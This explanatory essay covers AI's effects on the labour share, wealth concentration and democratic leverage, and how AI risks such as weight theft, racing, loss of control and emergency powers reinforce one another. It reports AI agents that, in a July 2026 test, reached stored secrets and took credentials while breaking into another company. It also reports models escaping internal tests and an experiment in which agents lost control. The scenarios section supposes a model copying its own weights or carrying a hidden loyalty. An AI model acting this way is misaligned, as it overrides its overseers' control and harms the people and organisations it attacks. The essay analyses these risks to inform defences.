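The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive in pay and benefits. What happens to it as machines multiply depends on how easily they can replace people. A standard formula is:

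*labour share = 1 ÷ (1 + R × k^((σ − 1)/σ))*

R is the initial ratio of capital income to labour income, and k is the factor by which capital per worker grows. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines can replace workers. In the table, the labour share starts at 60% and capital per worker increases tenfold.

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour share afterwards | Wages afterwards |
|---|---|---|
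| 0.5 (machines mostly need workers) | 94% | 2.4 times as high |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 32% | 1.9 times as high |
| Unlimited (machines replace workers perfectly) | 13% | No change |

With an elasticity of 2, workers' share of income falls by almost half, but their pay nearly doubles because the economy is 3.5 times as large. Most studies of past economies put the elasticity below 1, but a Nobel-level model could raise it by doing work that previously needed a person.

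In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that everyone earns from production. Their share is on track to be below half for the full year, for the first time since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). One percentage point of gross domestic income is about $330 billion a year, or roughly $2,000 per worker. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that corporate profits rose 23% in a year, reaching 13.37% of output, while the economy grew 6% before adjusting for inflation. Profits were therefore about 11.5% of output a year earlier.

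The decline in workers' share of income began in 2001, so AI did not start it. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) uses a slightly different measure, which covers businesses outside farming and fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in early 2026. It then fell to 52.7% by the third quarter, according to *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That is one point in six months, compared with an average of 0.4 points a year over the previous 26 years, but two quarters are too few to establish a trend. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists older causes, including automation, globalisation and weaker unions. The economist Gregory Daco thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026).

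AI may also have lowered the labour share without replacing any workers, because the companies that sell chips for data centres have made huge profits. American workers aren't clearly poorer. Their hourly pay and benefits rose 0.7% more than prices in the year to the third quarter, but Prior reports that by November hourly earnings were growing more slowly than prices.

Workers can also earn capital income, but most have little of it. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%. If income moved from wages to dividends, few workers would get it back as shareholders.

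### Would the gap keep growing?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would make inequality grow without natural limit. They borrow the argument from Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book held that wealth tends to grow faster than the economy and so becomes more concentrated. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers then, so saving more made workers scarcer relative to capital and raised their wages, as in the table's first row. If AI and robots could replace workers completely, saving would no longer raise wages. Nearly all income would go to owners of capital, and the families that saved most and found the best investments would hold a growing share of wealth.

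Trammell and Patel add that many of the best investments are private companies, which ordinary savers can't easily buy into. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, because cheap labour would no longer attract investment. They recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide.

The process could be slow, however. Suppose the country's total wealth grows by 10% a year, and a rich family's fortune grows by 12%:

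*growth in the family's share after t years = (1.12 ÷ 1.10)^t*

The family's share of all wealth doubles in about 38 years and rises sixfold in a century. It grows by only 20% in the first decade, so who owns stock when AI takes over most work would matter far more than differences in later saving.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, objects that people will keep wanting things from other people. As with jobs, that preference would probably protect only some workers' income. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that today's property rights would survive in a world where AI did all the work, so he thinks it makes little sense to predict who would own what a century later. His objection is a good reason to distrust the century-long forecast, but it offers little reassurance about the next twenty years.

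Fortunes also tend to break up. Only 34 of the people on Forbes magazine's first list of the 400 richest Americans, in 1982, were still on the list in 2014. Some had died, some had made poor investments, and new entrepreneurs had overtaken others. But AI could manage a fortune more reliably than most heirs do, and fewer new entrepreneurs would emerge if success depended mainly on how much computing power someone could already afford.

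### How large could a fortune get?

Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, the oil magnate who was the richest American of his time. Rockefeller's wealth equaled about 2% of the country's yearly output. In January 2026, 2% would have been $600 billion, and Musk already had about $700 billion, or 2.3%.

The comparison depends on what the fortunes are measured against. Total private wealth was perhaps four to five times yearly output in Rockefeller's day and is about six times now. Rockefeller's and Musk's fortunes each equal roughly 0.4% of the country's private wealth at the time, so Musk's looks comparable to Rockefeller's but not clearly unprecedented.

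Amodei expects much larger fortunes if Nobel-level models arrive. He imagines chip makers, AI developers and companies that sell AI applications together earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion. Some personal fortunes would run "well into the trillions". In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning at a rate of about $118 billion a year. Developers' revenue would therefore have to grow many times over, though chip makers already earn some of the rest.

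Whether an industry that size would create trillionaires depends on how its companies divide ownership. If three companies were worth $10 trillion each, a founder with 1.4% of one would have $140 billion, while someone with 42% would have $4.2 trillion. Economic growth would also shrink a trillion dollars relative to US output, from about 3% today to 1.5% if the economy doubled.

Even one such fortune could fund a lot of political spending. At a 5% return, $1 trillion yields $50 billion a year, about three times what all candidates, parties and outside groups spent on the 2024 US federal elections. AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026, a month after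 Amodei wrote that the company strives to be "a policy actor and not a political one".

Money doesn't guarantee political results. A public backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped decide the November midterms, according to Reuters. Research on American policy is mixed. When Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page accounted for the views of the rich and organised interests in a 2014 study, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on policy. But Alexander Branham and colleagues later showed that the rich and the middle class wanted the same thing on about 90% of issues, and that the rich won only 53% of the time when the two groups disagreed.

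Amodei also worries about a more direct connection between technology companies and the government. Data centres account for a substantial part of US growth, which gives the government a reason to protect the companies that build them. He thinks this already helps explain why technology companies seldom criticise the government and why the government opposes regulating AI. His own company's lawsuit against the Pentagon is an exception.

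### Would governments still need their citizens?

Governments listen to people partly because of elections. They also need workers to produce things, pay taxes and staff public services, and workers can strike or leave. Amodei calls this economic leverage democracy's ultimate backstop and fears that AI could remove it.

Governments that live on oil money often neglect education and political rights because their income doesn't depend on productive citizens, a problem economists call the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, since a state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would gain little by investing in its people. They recommend building technical defences against AI disasters so that governments have less reason to centralise control, spreading AI tools widely so that people stay economically useful,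 and strengthening democratic institutions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies the reasoning to culture as well as to the economy and the state. All three serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. If AI gradually replaced that participation, companies could use their wealth to change laws, and new laws could let them replace people faster. This could happen without anyone planning a coup or the models rebelling. Competition would make the process hard to stop, because a country that kept people in important jobs might fall behind one that didn't.

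Norway is a counterexample, with a great deal of oil, a strong democracy and a public investment fund worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per citizen. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 for some countries and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its experience shows that good institutions can survive a windfall. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so it doesn't show that those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed workers.

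The Gulf monarchies suggest that people could live comfortably while losing political power. Qatar's citizens receive generous benefits but can't vote out their ruler. Qatar is also a problem for the theory that people gain political power by doing necessary work, because foreigners do most of the work there and have even less political influence than citizens. Such work seems to give people power only if they are hard to replace and free to organise.

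Pensioners are a better reason for optimism, because their votes seem to protect them even though most of them don't work. Social Security and Medicare, the US programmes that mainly serve them, make up more than a third of federal spending. About 75% of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Drago and Laine could reply that pensioners paid into the system, and that younger workers support it because they expect to grow old too. People permanently replaced by AI would have neither advantage, but with large enough numbers they could outvote everyone else.

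The strongest version of the worry is therefore that elections might lose their force, because a government that no longer depended on its citizens economically would have less to lose by ignoring or manipulating them. In an established democracy, this would probably happen long after the first Nobel-level models arrive. People in a dictatorship have no vote to fall back on, so losing their economic leverage could matter almost at once.

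### What could spread the gains?

**Taxing capital** is the most direct remedy. Suppose labour and capital each receive half of national income, and a government taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%. It collects 20% of national income. If labour's share falls to 30%, it collects 18%, and would need to raise the capital rate to about 18% to close the gap. Also paying for a basic income that costs 10% of national income would require a capital rate of about 32%, which is high but not unheard of.

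Collecting the money is harder because American founders pay no income tax on the growth in their shares' value until they sell. If they die first, their heirs don't owe income tax on that gain either. Taxing such gains at death would close the largest gap without forcing founders to sell earlier.

The usual objection to taxing capital is that it discourages investment and so lowers wages. This concern is serious when machines need workers, but weakens as machines replace workers. Companies can also move profits abroad to avoid the tax. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, then exempted American multinationals from its main rules in January 2026. A worldwide tax like the one Trammell and Patel want looks very unlikely soon. Countries without AI companies could still tax AI services sold to their residents.

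**Public ownership** would give citizens a share of profits that doesn't depend on their wages. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But stakes in AI companies alone wouldn't replace anyone's salary. If the US government owned a fifth of Amodei's $30 trillion industry and paid out 4% of the stake's value each year, each adult would receive about $920. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would work better, because many of the gains will go to companies that use AI. It would also give the government less reason to shield AI companies from competition or regulation.

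**Competition law** can block mergers and stop cloud companies from favouring the developers they part-own. That should keep prices low, but it wouldn't raise the share of income that goes to workers, because AI from ten competing developers can replace as many workers as AI from one. Courts are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. The judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser and noted that AI had changed the market in the meantime.

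**Corporate governance** can limit what a company's leaders do with their power. Amodei doubts that ordinary rules, which mainly protect shareholders, are enough for AI companies. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build private military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing without accountability, or use their products for propaganda. Such promises would be more credible if outsiders could check them and the companies' leaders couldn't change them alone. Anthropic could start by publishing its trust agreement, so the public could see who can amend it.

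## How can one of these risks bring on another?

A stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, and an attack with that weapon could give a government grounds to watch its citizens more closely. Forecasts that treat each risk separately miss these links. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to disaster, treats misuse, runaway models, careless organisations and competition as routes that can overlap and affect one another.

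An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a link can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone steals a frontier model's weights, and that a theft would raise the chance of mass misuse from 2% to 10%. Then:

*chance of mass misuse = 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%*

If better security cuts the chance of theft to 5%, the total chance of misuse falls to 2.4%. Even perfect security would leave it at 2%. A defence that halved the chance of misuse, whether or not the weights were stolen, would do better, cutting the total to 1.8%. Compulsory screening of DNA orders might do this for biological attacks.

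The calculation assumes that theft causes the extra misuse. A company in a hurry might neglect both its security and its filters, so theft and misuse could often occur together without one causing the other. Stopping theft would then prevent less misuse than calculated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls races between developers a "risk amplifier" because they make every kind of AI risk more likely.

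### From hacking to theft to misuse

AI that is better at hacking makes model weights easier to steal, and people have already seen most of the steps in such a theft happen in practice. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's agents reached hundreds of stored secrets in the company's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Such secrets are typically passwords and access keys, which a thief could use to get closer to the weights. Nobody has publicly confirmed the remaining step, which is copying hundreds of gigabytes out of a leading developer's network without the owner noticing.

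A stolen model could also help the thief steal the next one. Repeat thefts should get harder over time if the victim defends itself with newer models than the thief has. But suppliers and cloud companies with older defences would be easier targets.

A stolen model can lead to mass misuse only if the thief runs it, removes its trained refusals, and then either carries out an attack or passes the model to someone who will. People have run open-weight models and removed their refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developers of such models can't see how anyone uses them.

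The last step is much less certain. States are the thieves most likely to succeed, but they would want to keep the copy secret and have little reason to arm terrorists. Mass misuse after a state theft would probably require a second leak, perhaps by a contractor. If states commit three-quarters of thefts, and the chance of mass misuse is 3% after a state theft and 10% after a gang theft, the total in the example drops from 3.6% to about 2.6%. So far, the link from theft to mass misuse is inferred from what people do with published weights.

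### From a narrower lead to less care

A developer that loses its lead might skip safety tests to win it back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains how this could spread. A company that spends less on safety can move faster and overtake its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player who chose "Safe" moved one step. Choosing "Unsafe" moved the player a step and a half and earned them more immediately, but each Unsafe choice raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

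Contrary to the two main hypotheses, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, players mostly reacted to each other. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same rose by 80 to 90%. When both had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a quarter, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

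These results support the idea that carelessness spreads between developers better than the idea that theft starts it. Theft also helps the side that is behind, so it might make the thief less desperate even as it makes the victim hurry. The closest real case is the Chinese distillation campaigns described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), but nobody has shown that they led an American developer to cut its testing.

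Economic models suggest that the wish to finish first could make catastrophe much more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. They start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%.

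Gan borrows the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real companies will race. It does show why they might, using a measure of accumulated danger, H:

*chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)*

At full speed, H is 1.39 and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three companies slowed down enough to add a month, H would fall by about 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe to about 73%. A company in Gan's model discounts the future by 0.25% a month and counts only a third of the danger it creates, so without a prize for finishing first, it would accept a month's delay for any fall in H above 0.0075. The delay would lower H by more than ten times that, so the prize is the only reason the company doesn't slow down.

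*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that rivals may race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This depends on each side believing that coming second would be infinitely bad, and companies that have overtaken each other several times are unlikely to believe that.

In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Constant leaks might therefore slow the race, even though occasional thefts would speed it up. But real thieves don't share their own discoveries, so the victim can still hope to pull ahead again.

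A speed limit that applied to everyone would break this link, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't include one. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties.

### From haste to loss of control

Haste is dangerous mainly because people in a hurry skip precautions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents did ordinary technical work. Loss of control rose from 0% to 55% when researchers both weakened an agent's constraints and gave it an opportunity to do something unsafe. Pressure to reach the goal made this only somewhat worse. In another 250 runs with both conditions present and no malicious instructions, the rate ranged from 30% to 92% across five models.

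The July break-in fits this pattern, since OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards and monitoring. But OpenAI left off the safeguards for the sake of the test, so the incident doesn't show that competition was to blame. Safety researchers who left leading laboratories in 2024 complained that release schedules were taking priority over safety. Containment that staff can't switch off to save time would help even if a company kept rushing.

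A model that escapes control could cause several of the other harms. It might copy its own weights to outside computers, which would be a form of insider theft. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligent model could send its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that had "little to lose and a lot to gain".

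That scenario is still hypothetical. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal tests and hacked companies in 2026. But OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the July break-in describe agents taking credentials and test code, not model weights. A model would also face some of the same obstacles as a human thief. Limits on outgoing data would slow it down, and it would need chips to run on.

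A government might also rely on a model that it can't trust. If it had stolen the model, it would probably lack the developer's training records and might not notice a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty. Fear of falling behind could still push it to use the model for military work. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker states might even automate decisions to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. The least convincing step is that leaders would hand over so much control, because they have strong personal reasons not to. A rule that people must approve any launch would also limit the damage from a bad model.

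### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

If any of these chains began, a government might want to stop the most dangerous AI development work. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that the government may no longer be able to do so by then. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development.

He starts with a possible agreement in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict some research. Rivals would inspect each other. The plan targets training because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips that could run it.

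Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken such an agreement and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Difficulty of reversing it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of a model that can spread by itself |
| Difficult | Untracked existing or new chips; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a world with more AI powers |
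| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

One of these developments can lead to another. By Barnett's count, eight of the other 14 could directly lead someone to create a catastrophically dangerous model. Smuggled chips, for example, leave few records, so an unmonitored group could use them for training. Better training methods reduce the number of chips the group would need. Estimates of this reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over six years at the slow rate, or in about 20 months at the fast rate.

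Stealing or publishing a model's weights does more lasting damage than most of the other developments, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Even ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. If a model could also spread by itself, stopping it might require extreme measures. A RAND report that Barnett cites considered electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and shutting down the internet, and even these measures might fail.

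Barnett says nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, so governments should act early. He recommends tracking chips, building tamper-resistant location devices into new ones, keeping chip production concentrated and starting talks between the United States and China. Amodei thinks that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep developing it. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

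Chips should be easier to track than models, because most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett also sets a demanding standard, under which a single dangerous model could make the agreement fail. A government that only wanted to slow the spread of dangerous abilities would have more time. But his argument for early tracking also applies to governments that don't want a halt, since slower development or shared safety rules would need much of the same monitoring.

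### Fear, anger and political power

Terrorist attacks have often led governments to expand their powers. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the government later used the act to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014, a federal oversight board could not identify a case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France kept a state of emergency for almost two years and wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

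Amodei fears that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead a country toward a surveillance state. There is strong historical evidence that attacks lead to emergency powers, although no AI-assisted mass attack has tested this. The evidence that emergency powers lead to dictatorship is much weaker, since the United States and France both remained democracies. AI could make the move to dictatorship easier by letting a few officials use powers that once required a large staff. Expiry dates on emergency powers help only if legislators let the powers lapse. Congress gave 16 parts of the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Agreeing on limits before an attack, while people are calm, would be more reliable.

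Mass unemployment could lead to bad decisions more slowly. Amodei worries that it would force countries to deal with the other risks amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest. A frightened government might choose quick, visible measures, such as banning data centres, over duller work like screening DNA orders. Nationwide protests against data centres took place in July 2026, even though there had been no mass job losses.

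The historical evidence for this link is mixed. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014 and found that far-right parties' vote share rose by about 30% after financial crises, but they didn't find the same pattern after ordinary recessions. Anger could also improve policy, since Barnett notes that displacement might reduce public support for further AI development, which would make restraint easier. The weakest step is therefore the one from anger to worse security decisions. Prompt income support for displaced workers could also prevent much of the anger.

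Job loss could also weaken citizens' influence over government by taking away their economic leverage. This argument is untested, since no country has automated enough work. The danger would be greater if the government could also watch everyone cheaply, because organising opposition would become harder just as strikes became less effective.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could permanently ruin civilisation. A "decisive" catastrophe is an abrupt event, usually caused by a single superintelligent system that affects everything at once. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken institutions in different parts of society until an event that a healthier society would survive causes a collapse.

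Most of the chains here would stop well short of ending civilisation, but the distinction still helps to sort them.

| Link | How the harm arrives | Evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking leads to theft | Suddenly | Partly observed | Isolated networks, limits on outgoing data |
| Theft leads to mass misuse | Suddenly | Inferred | DNA screening, faster software repairs |
| A narrower lead leads to less care | Gradually | Inferred from an experiment and models | A speed limit for all developers |
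| Haste leads to loss of control | Gradually, then suddenly | Partly observed | Containment that staff can't skip |
| Loss of control leads to copied weights | Suddenly | Argued | Limits on outgoing data, control of chips |
| A state relies on a model it can't trust | Gradually, then suddenly | Argued | Human approval of weapons launches |
| An attack leads to emergency powers | Suddenly, with lasting effects | Observed without AI | Limits agreed in advance |
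| A labour shock leads to poor security decisions | Gradually | Argued | Prompt income support |
| Job loss weakens citizens' hold on government | Gradually | Argued | Secure elections, taxes on capital |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake media have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people no longer believe official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

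A story like this can seem more likely than it is, because each step sounds plausible. If five steps had to follow one another and each had a 50% chance, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. But many other sequences could lead to a similar collapse, so the low chance of one story is weak evidence that collapse is unlikely.

A stronger objection is that societies have recovered from very large shocks. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But world output, which fell by about 3% in 2020, passed its earlier level the next year, partly because the same connections let countries share vaccines and research. Her argument would be stronger for a crisis that damaged what societies need to recover, such as power grids and public trust.

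Sudden and accumulating catastrophes call for different institutions. For sudden ones, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulating ones, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Qiao and colleagues similarly recommend testing before release where harm would be hard to reverse, and steady monitoring where it builds up slowly. They found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

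## When does protection against one risk make another worse?

Kasirzadeh recommends central control of AI development to guard against sudden catastrophes, but this would give a few people exclusive access to the most powerful models, which is one of the conditions that make a coup easier. Other defences have similar drawbacks, because measures that keep a model away from criminals often also keep it away from auditors, defenders and ordinary citizens.

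### Publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights makes people less dependent on a few companies or one government, but nobody can take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI describes the problem as giving individuals broad control over the tools they use, but not so much power that any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others.

The benefit is smaller than it first appears, because citizens would need data centres to match a government's millions of copies of a model. A terrorist may need only a few copies. Still, even a few would be useful to newspapers and auditors.

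Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which developers publish weights only with credible evidence that they can control the risks, and share riskier models under restrictions. The main weakness of voluntary tiers is that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If ten developers could each publish such a model, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding it back, the chance that all ten do is only 11%.

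Delaying a model's publication would ease the conflict for hacking, because defenders could first use the model privately for some months to find and repair flaws. A delay does much less for biology, because a dangerous virus would still be dangerous afterward, so leaving virology out of the training data is a better compromise there.

### Keeping secrets from thieves and overseers

Protection against spies depends on limiting what each person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a scale of security levels for research insights. Each higher level divides information, staff and systems into stricter compartments, and companies might need government help to reach the top two. But if few people understand a whole project, few can notice that its leaders are building a secret loyalty into a model. Government help could also give officials early access to the model while keeping the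 public uninformed.

Suppose each person who knows the whole project has a 1% chance of leaking it to a rival. If the leaders abuse the project, each employee has a 5% chance of reporting them, while an outside auditor, whose job is to look for abuse, has a 50% chance.

| Who knows the whole project | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone reports abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 employees | 63% | 99% |
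| 10 employees | 10% | 40% |
| 10 employees and 5 auditors | 14% | 98% |

These numbers are invented and assume that people act independently. They suggest that a few well-chosen outsiders can restore most of the accountability that compartments remove, with little loss of secrecy.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so an audit today could miss a model's carefully hidden loyalty.

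Amodei wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and has begun working with such evaluators. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and a government running a secret project could refuse to give the evaluators security clearances.

Companies can also protect weights more strictly than methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 security for its weights and level 2 for its research insights. Many researchers could still see how a model is trained, but very few could copy the weights. But a spy could also learn the methods more easily.

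### Safeguards that block defenders

When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, its staff had to give a model a large volume of real attack commands and malicious code from their logs. Commercial providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. This also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

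The attacking agents had no such restrictions, because OpenAI had left its public safeguards off for the test. In this case the safeguards on commercial models hindered only the defenders. The safeguards are still useful because they block attackers who rely on public products, and Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against them. It advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack happens.

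Vetted access is the main way providers try to solve this problem without removing safeguards for everyone. A provider checks who a user is and what work they do, relaxes the filters for that account, and keeps monitoring it. OpenAI started a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic offers its less restricted Mythos model only to vetted users.

Suppose 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers apply for access to a leading model, and the checks approve 95% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers. Then 9,405 defenders and 5 attackers get access, which is far better than blocking or admitting everyone. But five attackers could do a lot of damage with the model, so monitoring after approval matters as much as the first check. The spies who used Claude in 2025 pretended to work for security firms, and a criminal could also steal an approved account.

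Vetting also tends to favour large, well-known organisations over volunteer software maintainers and small foreign hospitals. Providers could reduce this problem by letting trusted local security groups vouch for applicants. The groups would have to vouch in advance, because someone responding to a break-in can't wait a week for approval.

Even with fast approval, Hugging Face would have had to send its sensitive logs outside its own servers. Some defenders will still need open-weight models, which they can run themselves. But the loose safeguards that make such a model useful to defenders also make it useful to attackers.

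### Watching everyone to stop a few

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether mass surveillance could become necessary. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones bring both benefits and harms, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and nobody knows whether the urn contains a black one.

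Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if hardly anyone wanted to destroy a city, a few people would, and governments couldn't stop them all. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

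- Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve serious global coordination problems.
- People have such varied motives that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers four kinds of remedy: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour.

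Bostrom does not recommend building this system now, and he warns that preparing it would be risky even if nobody intended to use it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that better surveillance and a world government with no rivals could make a totalitarian regime permanent. A society that accepted such surveillance to prevent one catastrophe might therefore end up under a totalitarian regime it couldn't escape.

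The system would also have to be almost perfect. If 800 people worldwide want to cause a pandemic, and surveillance has an independent 99% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 800 is about 0.03%. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, that is 8 million innocent people. Catching 99% of the 800 would still help a great deal if most of them would fail anyway, but Bostrom's argument matters most if a single person could succeed.

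Current evidence doesn't show that AI has created the vulnerable world Bostrom describes. His threshold of 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion deaths, some 12,000 times the threshold used in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biological risk. Novices in the Active Site trial also struggled with laboratory work even with leading models. A more capable model could change this, so the hypothesis is a good reason to prepare, though not to put everyone under surveillance now.

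For biological weapons, governments can watch materials instead of people. Screening DNA orders and testing sewage reveal very little about individual citizens. As long as attackers need specialised supplies, these measures can provide much of the protection that watching people would, while giving governments far less power over citizens. They would fail if an attacker needed only common materials, as in Bostrom's nuclear example.

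### Slowing down while rivals continue

In January 2026, Amodei thought that substantially slowing AI was untenable, but by September he had largely changed his mind. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of research on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

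Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wrote that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

On November 30, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Its *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while AI keeps improving. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

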